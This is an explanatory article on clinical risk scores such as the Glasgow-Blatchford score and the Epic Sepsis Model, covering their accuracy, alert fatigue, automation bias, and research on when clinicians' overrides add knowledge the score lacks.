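# Automated risk scores and clinicians' ability to know when to override them

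## What is a clinical risk score, and what does it mean for one to be wrong?

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates, from a patient's data, the chance that a specific event will happen to them within a set time. The event may be death, readmission, transfer to intensive care, or the onset of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Doctors add up some scores by hand, and hospital software computes others from the electronic health record, often without anyone asking for them. The clinician remains responsible for the decision, and hospitals count on them to disregard the score when it is wrong. How well clinicians can do this depends partly on what "wrong" means, and people use the word for several different situations.

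### Two scores

Emergency departments use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for patients with bleeding from the oesophagus, stomach or upper bowel. Researchers in the United Kingdom created it in 2000 from the data of 1,748 patients, according to *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*, a review of such tools. It estimates the risk that the patient will need a blood transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, list nine inputs. Eight of them carry points, and the ninth, the patient's sex, only determines how many points a given haemoglobin value is worth. Abbas, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Myocardial Injury in Patients Presenting With Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, set out the points in full:

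| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Blood urea (mmol/L) | 6.5 to under 8: 2; 8 to under 10: 3; 10 to 25: 4; over 25: 6 |
| Haemoglobin, men (g/dL) | 12 to under 13: 1; 10 to under 12: 3; under 10: 6 |
| Haemoglobin, women (g/dL) | 10 to under 12: 1; under 10: 6 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 100 to under 110: 1; 90 to under 100: 2; under 90: 3 |
| Pulse of 100 or more | 1 |
| Black, tarry stools | 1 |
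| Fainting | 2 |
| Liver disease | 2 |
| Heart failure | 2 |

All other values score zero, so the total runs from 0 to 23. A man with a urea of 7.0, a haemoglobin of 12.5, a systolic pressure of 105, a pulse of 104 and black stools scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 points. United States and international guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home and have further tests as outpatients, so this man stays in hospital. A doctor who doubts his score can redo the sum and see where each point came from.

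The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a proprietary model that the software company Epic builds into its electronic health record. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines many decision trees, uses 66 features of the patient's record and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a patient with a score of 40 is at higher risk than a patient with a score of 20, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. If the screen shows only the number, without the inputs or how the model combined them, the clinician has an unexplained score.

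### The terms

A threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert or a protocol calls for action. Guidelines set the threshold for the Glasgow-Blatchford score at 2, the lowest total at which they no longer suggest discharge. Where a score is a true probability, the choice of threshold implies a judgement about harms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian tumours, for which experts often recommend advanced cancer surgery from a 10% risk of malignancy. If B is the benefit of that surgery to a woman with a malignant tumour and H is its harm to a woman with a benign one, the two balance at a risk of *t* when *t*B = (1 − *t*)H, so a threshold of *t* implies that B is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as large as H. At 10% the ratio is 9, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary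 operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%, which imply ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Two competent surgeons can therefore accept the same estimate for the same woman and act differently, and a clinician who overrides an alert may disagree with the threshold while accepting the risk estimate.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

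Calibration is how well a model's stated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event, and the same holds at every other level of risk. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

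The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for patients who have the event. It depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 80 of every 100 patients who will develop sepsis and for 10 of every 100 who will not. Among 1,000 patients of whom 30 develop sepsis, it produces 24 true alerts and 97 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 20%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 develop sepsis, the same alert has a positive predictive value of 77%.

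An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from what the score or its alert suggests. A doctor can override a score by admitting a bleeding patient who scores 0 or by sending home a patient who scores 4. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against better evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. For example, a nurse may see a patient become confused and breathless but wait because no sepsis alert has appeared. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) contrasts this bias with algorithmic aversion, in which people treat a system's advice as inferior and refrain from using it.

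Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the research literature has not defined the term well. For example, a doctor relies on the score appropriately if they discharge a patient on a sound score of 1, then admit the next patient because that patient's score of 1 rests on a mistyped blood result. Raees and Papangelis report a stricter definition, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This requirement matters when a score is usually right. If the score points to the right action for 95 patients in 100, a doctor who always obeys it will be right 95 times without having shown that ability. A questionnaire about trust doesn't measure the ability either, because trust is an attitude towards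 the system, while reliance is what the person does in each case.

### Four things people call a wrong score

The simplest way for a score to be wrong is for an input to be faulty or missing. If someone types 13.1 for a man's haemoglobin of 9.1, his Glasgow-Blatchford score will be six points too low. If nobody asks whether he fainted, it may be missing two more. Automated models have the same weakness. On the developer's recommendation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) excluded Epic scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, because such early scores vary widely. An input can also be faulty less visibly, if one hospital defines or measures it differently from the hospital whose data the developers used. A clinician can correct these errors by overriding the score if they see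 the input or have a better value. Correcting the entry and recomputing the score is better, because a wrong value left in the record will also affect the next score.

A model can also misjudge the risk when every input is correct. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes several causes. The developers may have had data on too few patients, or may have chosen poor predictors or an unsuitable type of model. The patients at the hospital that uses the model may differ from those in the original data, and even at one hospital, patients and treatments change over the years. If a model gives a 10% risk to a group of patients of whom 25 in 100 develop sepsis at this hospital, the estimate is wrong for the whole group, but no single patient's outcome reveals the error, because most patients would not develop sepsis at either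 rate. Overrides only partly correct this. A doctor who knows that the scores run low for transplant patients, for example, can allow for it, but learning this requires counting outcomes over many patients, and the lasting fix is for the hospital to update the model.

A score can also be right given its inputs while the clinician knows something more. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them, and the patient's record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask. Suppose that 100 patients share the same nine inputs and five of them go on to need treatment. An estimate of 5% for each is then perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that ten of the 100 take a blood thinner, including three of the five who need treatment. The risk is then 30% for a patient who takes one and about 2% for a patient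 who does not. The score's 5% is still correct, but a doctor who asks about medication has a more useful number for the individual patient. In symbols, with Y for the event, X for the inputs and U for what only the clinician can observe, the score estimates P(Y | X) and the doctor can try to judge P(Y | X, U).

Bedside information, meaning anything the clinician knows about the patient that is not among the score's inputs, can lower a risk as well as raise it. A woman whose haemoglobin has been 9.5 for years gets the same six points as a woman whose haemoglobin fell to 9.5 overnight. Override exists for this situation, because the score would still lack this information after its inputs were corrected or the model was recalibrated. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test of whether doctors draw on such knowledge or only add noise, and applied it to emergency-room decisions.

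Finally, a score is not wrong merely because a low-risk patient has the event, though people often call it wrong. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk, about 20 of them should have the event, and the model would be overestimating if none did. Even in the best possible model, two patients with identical values can have different outcomes, which, as Barreñada and colleagues write, "does not invalidate the prediction". The same is true when a patient with a 60% risk stays well. In these cases nobody had grounds for an override at the time of the decision, so a doctor who happened to admit one of the 20 was lucky.

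Bad luck and missing knowledge are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A risk estimate gives the frequency of an event in a group of similar patients, and every patient belongs to many such groups, depending on which facts are used to form them. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that a truly individual risk does not exist. In practice, the difficulty appears in hindsight, as when a patient with a score of 1 goes home and bleeds that night, and a reviewer then finds that she was taking a blood thinner and nobody had asked about it. Her bleed had looked like one of the few expected among patients with low scores, but now it looks as if somebody should have overridden the score.

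### Followed or overridden, right or wrong

Crossing the quality of the score with the clinician's response gives four outcomes. "Following" here includes doing nothing when no alert appears.

| | Clinician follows the score | Clinician overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | Appropriate reliance: a patient with a sound score of 1 goes home | Under-reliance: the doctor dismisses a sound alert and treatment starts late |
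| **Score wrong** | Over-reliance: a patient goes home on a score of 1 that rests on a mistyped blood result | Appropriate reliance: the doctor notices the mistake and admits the patient |

The two failures are over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias leads to over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes an example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an AI system's accurate diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. A measure that reduces one failure can easily increase the other. If a hospital's staff were told to ignore the sepsis alert, they would stop over-relying on it, but they would also miss patients whom only the alert had identified.

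The table requires each score to be classed as right or wrong, which is not readily done with a probability. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases with a known answer, such as a scan with a confirmed tumour. For a risk score in use, the most defensible reading is that the score is wrong when it points to a different action from the one supported by the information obtainable at the time. What later happens to the patient is weak evidence of whether the score was wrong. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been one of the many false alarms, or the patient may have been at high risk and lucky. If the doctor follows the alert and gives antibiotics, the treatment may prevent the event and make a correct alert look false.

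The table also doesn't record how the clinician arrived at the decision. A doctor who had already decided to admit a patient before seeing a high score agrees with the score without relying on it. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore make one decision before seeing the advice and another afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design to define over-reliance more narrowly than the table does, as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The table's broader definition also includes people who were wrong before they saw the wrong advice, so two experiments can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

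## How do clinicians use risk scores in daily work?

On a ward, an alert reaches clinicians in the middle of other work, whereas in an experiment a doctor can decide on a case before seeing the software's advice. Clinicians may respond to the alert with a click, a phone call or a visit to the bedside, or they may do nothing. Sepsis alerts are a good example because hundreds of US hospitals use them and researchers have repeatedly tested one of the most common, the Epic Sepsis Model.

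### From the record to the bedside

Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) describe a typical scene in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. At 2 a.m., an early-warning system flags a patient on a medical ward for possible sepsis and pages a nurse. The patient has no fever and seems well, and this is the system's third sepsis alert of the shift. Someone has to decide within seconds whether to believe the alert.

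The second version of the Epic model uses data that staff have already entered: the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). When one of its 15-minute scores passes the threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Hospitals also choose how staff follow up on alerts. To separate true alerts from false ones, Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen the patient at the bedside or the team discuss flagged patients together.

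Depending on the product and the hospital, clinicians may be able to dismiss the alert, record an assessment of the patient, or mute further alerts for some hours. If they agree that sepsis is likely, the protocol usually calls for a "bundle" of steps: a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, then cultures to find the infection, antibiotics and often intravenous fluid. For septic patients with low blood pressure, guidelines recommend around 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*), or about two litres for a 70 kg patient. If the pressure stays low, clinicians give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. US hospitals also have to report on the quality of their sepsis care, so doctors may feel institutional as well as legal pressure to follow the bundle.

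An override can happen at any of these points, often without the clinician clicking anything. The nurse may examine the patient and decide not to call the doctor. The doctor may order the lactate test but hold back the antibiotics. Either may leave the alert unanswered because they are busy with someone else, which looks the same in the log as deliberate disagreement.

### How often the Epic alert is right

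The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

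By these figures, about 12 of every 100 hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. For every 100 such stays, about 25 other patients had sepsis but triggered no alert. Of the 12 patients the model caught, nine received antibiotics on time and about three did not. The alert could have helped those three most, but staff would have had to find them among 97 others.

Part of the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Another likely problem was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score rises partly because of what the doctor already suspected. In a later study, which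 Dutta and colleagues cite, the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In a 2025 emergency-department study by Currey and Tarabichi, the new version had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the old one. Three studies in 2026 also covered hospital inpatients. In the table, "sensitivity" is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and all figures count each hospital visit once.

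| Study | Version and visits | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First; about 38,500 | 6 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, tuned to each of four health systems; 227,091 | 14 to 37 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally; 198,494 | 9 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
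| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned; 31,951 | 25 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version finds many more of the patients with sepsis, but most of its alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by running both versions on the same patients. At equal sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one. The new version's figures may be too high, because clinicians at the four health systems were seeing its alerts. A doctor who orders cultures and antibiotics in response to an alert helps create the record that researchers later count as sepsis. The other two studies avoided this problem by running the model without showing clinicians its alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that its positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

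Clinicians also see alerts one at a time, and a patient whose score stays high can trigger several. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours.

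Experience with the score at one hospital may not carry over to another. Reaching 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Alerts can still be useful, because an unnecessary check is much less serious than a missed case of sepsis. A clinician can reasonably check many false alerts to find one true one. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. The evidence for the Epic model is thinner. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting better outcomes, which compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert. They warn that staff who watch more closely for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among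 diagnosed patients even if care doesn't improve.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and trusting

Logs record whether someone responded to an alert but rarely why. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore held video calls with 24 intensive-care clinicians, who thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from a hospital database. The software in the study recommended treatments rather than scoring risk. It sorted each patient into one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on which treatments were associated with survival in past records.

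Participants treated one patient without the software and three with it. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the software's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done, so the study can show how people handle disagreement but not how often it arises. Nobody knew the right answer for any of the four patients, and the researchers measured agreement instead of accuracy.

Seven clinicians ignored the software and kept to plans based on their own assessments. In three of their 21 decisions, they did not mention its recommendation. Others in this group criticised the recommendation or felt some doubt because of it, but did not change their plans. They could usually name a reason for their confidence, such as that the patient was young, had a healthy heart and had lost a lot of fluid.

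The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant accepting only parts of the recommendation. One might accept the vasopressor but add fluid that the software had not advised, or agree with the plan but start with fluid and wait a couple of hours before giving the drug. Some accepted the general direction but rejected the dose. One clinician compared 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Negotiators accepted the software's advice more readily when the patient seemed stable. One who had wanted to try fluid first accepted vasopressors, saying "I think it's a coin toss anyway". Even so, the software did not influence half of this group's decisions.

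Three clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. They accepted it when they were unsure and rejected it when they were confident. The remaining two trusted the software enough to accept at least part of its advice every time. One of them read a higher score on the screen as proof that such patients had done better. The score was an estimate from past records, and nobody had tested that estimate by using it to guide treatment.

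Participants changed their plan to match the software's advice completely in only 12 of the 72 decisions they made with it. Without the software, 63% of decisions matched the treatment that most senior doctors chose, compared with 50% with it. Most of the decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice did not fully match the software's advice either. The difference between 63% and 50% was not statistically significant, but it suggests that advice can affect a decision even when the clinician does not fully follow it.

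A risk score is a single number, so clinicians can't accept part of it and reject the rest, but they can adjust how they respond. A doctor who is unsure whether to trust a sepsis alert can repeat the blood pressure measurement, order a lactate test and come back in an hour. This may be the most sensible response to an alert that is right one time in eight, but it doesn't fit either category in a log that records only "accepted" or "dismissed".

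### What makes staff respond

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. The paper adds that most systems report responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff. Of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, only 38% concerned patients with confirmed sepsis, so clinicians evidently don't need alerts to be right most of the time before they will look at them.

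Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of these hospitals to learn why. Most could not explain how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked whether vital signs had crossed fixed limits. They didn't consider this a problem. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on many patients, because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had seen how its developers validated it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes. Many thought of TREWS as a second pair of eyes and said they still made the diagnosis themselves.

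Repeated alerts annoyed clinicians. The hospital's previous alert used fixed rules, and one physician called it "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test every time the physician opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. An alert was also likely to fail if staff could not check it. Physicians wanted to confirm a warning by looking at the patient, which is impossible if the warning comes before any symptoms. At their request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave clinicians something to verify but sacrificed some of the early warning that such a model is meant to provide. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

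The team behind TREWS conducted these interviews at a single hospital where the system was popular, so the interviews are better evidence of what helps an alert succeed than of how alerts usually fare. Studies from elsewhere mention similar things, though. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study of a hospital program called Sepsis Watch, staff discussed the tool's accuracy, the settings where it was useful and how much they valued talking to a person about an alert. The program had created a new role, the Sepsis Watch nurse. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on staff views, lists false alarms, complexity and opaque algorithms among the reasons for distrust. It also found that staff valued a prediction more when the patient's data were unclear and when the alert came with a specific action to take.

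### What an override rate can show

Medication alerts have a longer history, and their override rates are often quoted as a warning. *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, from the trade outlet HealthExec, summarises research by Karen Nanji and colleagues on about two million medication orders. (CDS stands for clinical decision support.) The orders triggered 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, or 53%. They overrode 77% of alerts about patients' allergies, 78% of those related to kidney function and 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

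A medication alert is easier to judge than a risk score. It appears when a doctor orders a particular drug, and it gives a reason the doctor can check, such as a recorded penicillin allergy. If the patient has taken penicillin safely since the allergy was recorded, the doctor has a clear reason to continue with the order, and a reviewer can later follow that reasoning from the chart. By contrast, a sepsis alert concerns the patient's whole condition and may come with no reason. It doesn't interrupt a particular order, so the clinician overrides it by continuing with care as planned.

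For either kind of alert, a high override rate alone doesn't show whether a clinician has good judgement. In the 100 Michigan hospital stays described earlier, 12 alerts were true and 88 were false. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the 88 false alerts, but one who dismissed 88 at random would have the same override rate and act on only one or two of the 12 patients with sepsis.

The share of overrides that reviewers find appropriate mainly reflects how many alerts were false, rather than how well clinicians judge them. If 88 of 100 sepsis alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses all 100 unread will have 88% of those overrides rated appropriate, despite missing all 12 patients with sepsis. To measure judgement, researchers need to track separately how often clinicians act on true alerts and how often they dismiss false ones. A clinician who dismisses true and false alerts equally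 often is not telling them apart.

### Alert fatigue, and who answers the alert

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts, or dismiss them automatically, after seeing many that were false or unimportant. Limongi (2026), in the editorial *Deciding with the machine*, imagines a night nurse who receives a third sepsis alert about patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. He contrasts her with an inexperienced colleague who shows automation bias by delaying a report of a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged it. The same ward can have both problems, and a nurse who ignores the alerts may still feel reassured when there are none.

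Alert fatigue is partly a reasonable response to frequent false alerts. If checking a patient takes five minutes and there are 24 false alerts for every true one, staff spend about two hours to find one case, and that time comes from other patients. But the fatigue is dangerous because clinicians start dismissing every alert by reflex. They no longer use what they know about the patient to decide, so they dismiss the true alerts along with the false ones.

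Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, which silences the later alert that would have been useful.

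The burden also falls unevenly across professions. Limongi argues that nurses receive most of the signals from such systems and have the least say in their design. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that a new tool can move work from physicians to nurses, pharmacists and care managers without anyone acknowledging it. Nurses and physicians also make different decisions. At the TREWS hospital, emergency department nurses used alerts to have a physician see patients sooner and to start some of the work at triage, while physicians used them to reconsider a diagnosis.

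In a hospital where a nurse screens each alert first, she can override an alert by not calling the doctor, who may never learn about it. If she does call, the doctor hears both the score and her impression of the patient, which the screen doesn't provide. But if the protocol requires her to call about every alert, she can't override any of them, and a doctor who is not at the bedside has to decide whether to come.

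## What can a clinician know that the score does not?

A nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis alert learns things the software has no access to, such as how the patient looks and what the family has noticed. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether such knowledge makes an expert's predictions better than a formula's, and most of their evidence favours the formula.

### The broken leg

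The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the dispute in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "statistical prediction" to mean a forecast made by applying a fixed rule, based on the rates in past cases, to data about a person, and "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's informal judgment from the same data.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) places Meehl between two opposing views. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that group frequencies don't determine an individual's chances. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, any one of them is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the causes in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill rejected this kind of objection. If every patient were unique, he thought, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because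 they too choose what worked for earlier patients.

Meehl ended up closer to Hill, but he allowed for exceptions. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to disregard the table and put the chance of his going near zero.

The example is persuasive because nobody can dispute the fracture, and it almost certainly keeps him at home. A doctor's reason for overriding a risk score is usually weaker. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient looks unwell, and many patients who look unwell recover without treatment.

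### Too many broken legs

When clinicians claimed that a case was an exception to the table, a "broken leg", Meehl wanted someone to check how often such claims had proved right. If a clinician's record was still worse than the table's, he advised ignoring the claim.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Two prison psychiatrists had judged the same men. Among the men each method predicted would comply with parole, the total was right for 86% and the psychiatrists for 85% and 80%. Among those predicted to violate it, the total was right for 51% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. The total was at most slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist in each group, but it gave a prediction for every man, while the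 psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews found the same pattern. Recht summarises the best-known one, a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons by William Grove and colleagues (2000). The formula was more accurate than clinicians by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons and about as accurate in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions favoured the formula in 52% and the clinicians in 10%. Clinicians seldom beat the formula, but they often matched it, so these figures don't show that clinicians predict badly.

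How well clinicians compare with a formula also depends on the formula. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to predict suicide and self-harm. In one meta-analysis, clinicians identified only 31% of the people who later harmed themselves. Many of the standard questionnaires were also poor. In a 2018 study by Randall and colleagues, clinicians predicted suicide attempts slightly better than a widely used questionnaire (AUC 0.73 against 0.67) but predicted deaths by suicide less well (0.55 against 0.68), although the clinicians' figure for deaths was very imprecise. Kimbrel and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 for their own checklist. They tested it mainly on a survey of the general population, where most people are at very low risk and easy to rank, so the figure doesn't show how the checklist would compare with a clinician's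 judgement of patients already in care.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in "Clinical versus actuarial judgment", a 1989 article in *Science*, that broken-leg cases don't give clinicians an advantage. In their view, clinicians find too many exceptions and so overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones. Suppose a formula gives the right answer for 90 of 100 patients. If a doctor overrides it for five of the ten patients it got wrong and 15 of the 90 it got right, the number of right answers falls to 80. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, which is hard to achieve against a formula that is usually right.

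The same doctor has some ability to tell good scores from bad ones, because they overrode half of the formula's wrong answers but only a sixth of its right ones. The total doesn't show this because the formula was right much more often than it was wrong, which gave the doctor more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Why the formula usually wins

According to Recht, Meehl's result is true almost by definition. In Meehl's contest, the clinician and the formula get the same data and are graded on their average performance. Suppose that among patients who share the same data, a fraction *q* have the event. A common grade for probability forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If everyone in the group gets the same forecast, the average is *q*(1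 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and statistical methods are designed to estimate such rates.

The 100 bleeding patients imagined earlier show both the strength and the limit of this argument. They share the same nine Glasgow-Blatchford inputs, and five of them need treatment. Giving all of them a 5% risk produces a Brier score of 0.0475. A doctor who gives half of them 0% and half 10%, based on hunches unrelated to their outcomes, does slightly worse, at 0.05. But a doctor who asks about blood thinners, then gives 30% to the ten patients who take one and 2% to the rest, improves the score to 0.041. This doctor used a fact that the formula didn't have, which the rules of Meehl's contest forbid but doctors on a ward are free to do.

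The argument also concerns the best possible formula for the patients at hand. A hospital's actual score may be much worse, partly because medical risk assessments can go decades without an update, as Recht points out. Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians, whose expertise he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. His claim that formulas do better covered only questions with few possible answers and data that a machine could read.

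### How a less accurate clinician can still add something

Alur and colleagues use a small model to separate accuracy from knowledge. Let the outcome be

Y = X + U + noise,

where the formula sees only X and the clinician sees both X and U. The three parts are independent and average zero, so the formula's best prediction is X itself. The clinician reasons more crudely and registers only whether X and U are above or below zero. Their prediction is sign(X) + sign(U) + noise, where "sign" is +1 or −1 and the noise stands for mood, fatigue and other irrelevant influences.

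Suppose two patients both have X = 3, but one has U = 0.5 and the other has U = −0.5. Without noise, their outcomes are 3.5 and 2.5. The formula predicts 3 for both and is off by 0.5 each time. The clinician predicts 2 and 0, which is much less accurate, but correctly identifies which patient will do worse (if a higher Y is worse). The formula can't do this, however much data its developers collect, because both patients have the same X.

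Now imagine a second clinician who ignores U and predicts sign(X) + noise. A formula may beat both clinicians, and an accuracy table would not reveal that only the first one knows something extra. What distinguishes them is how they treat patients with the same X. If a clinician adds nothing, then among patients with identical inputs the clinician's decision is unrelated to what happens next. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Ŷ is the clinician's prediction. Alur and colleagues test it with a procedure they call ExpertTest:

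1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions. An error is an admission that proved unnecessary or a discharge that proved unsafe.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient receives the one the doctors made for the other. Leave the outcomes alone and count the errors again.
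4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors used only the inputs, plus some randomness, each patient in an identical pair was equally likely to get either of the pair's two decisions. Swapping those decisions should then raise the error count about as often as it lowers it. If the real decisions produced fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have been responding to something outside the inputs that also helps predict the outcome. The test doesn't require a theory of how doctors think or a record of U.

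### The bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated each decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a discharge followed by readmission within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The researchers first compared the doctors with simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score:

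| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

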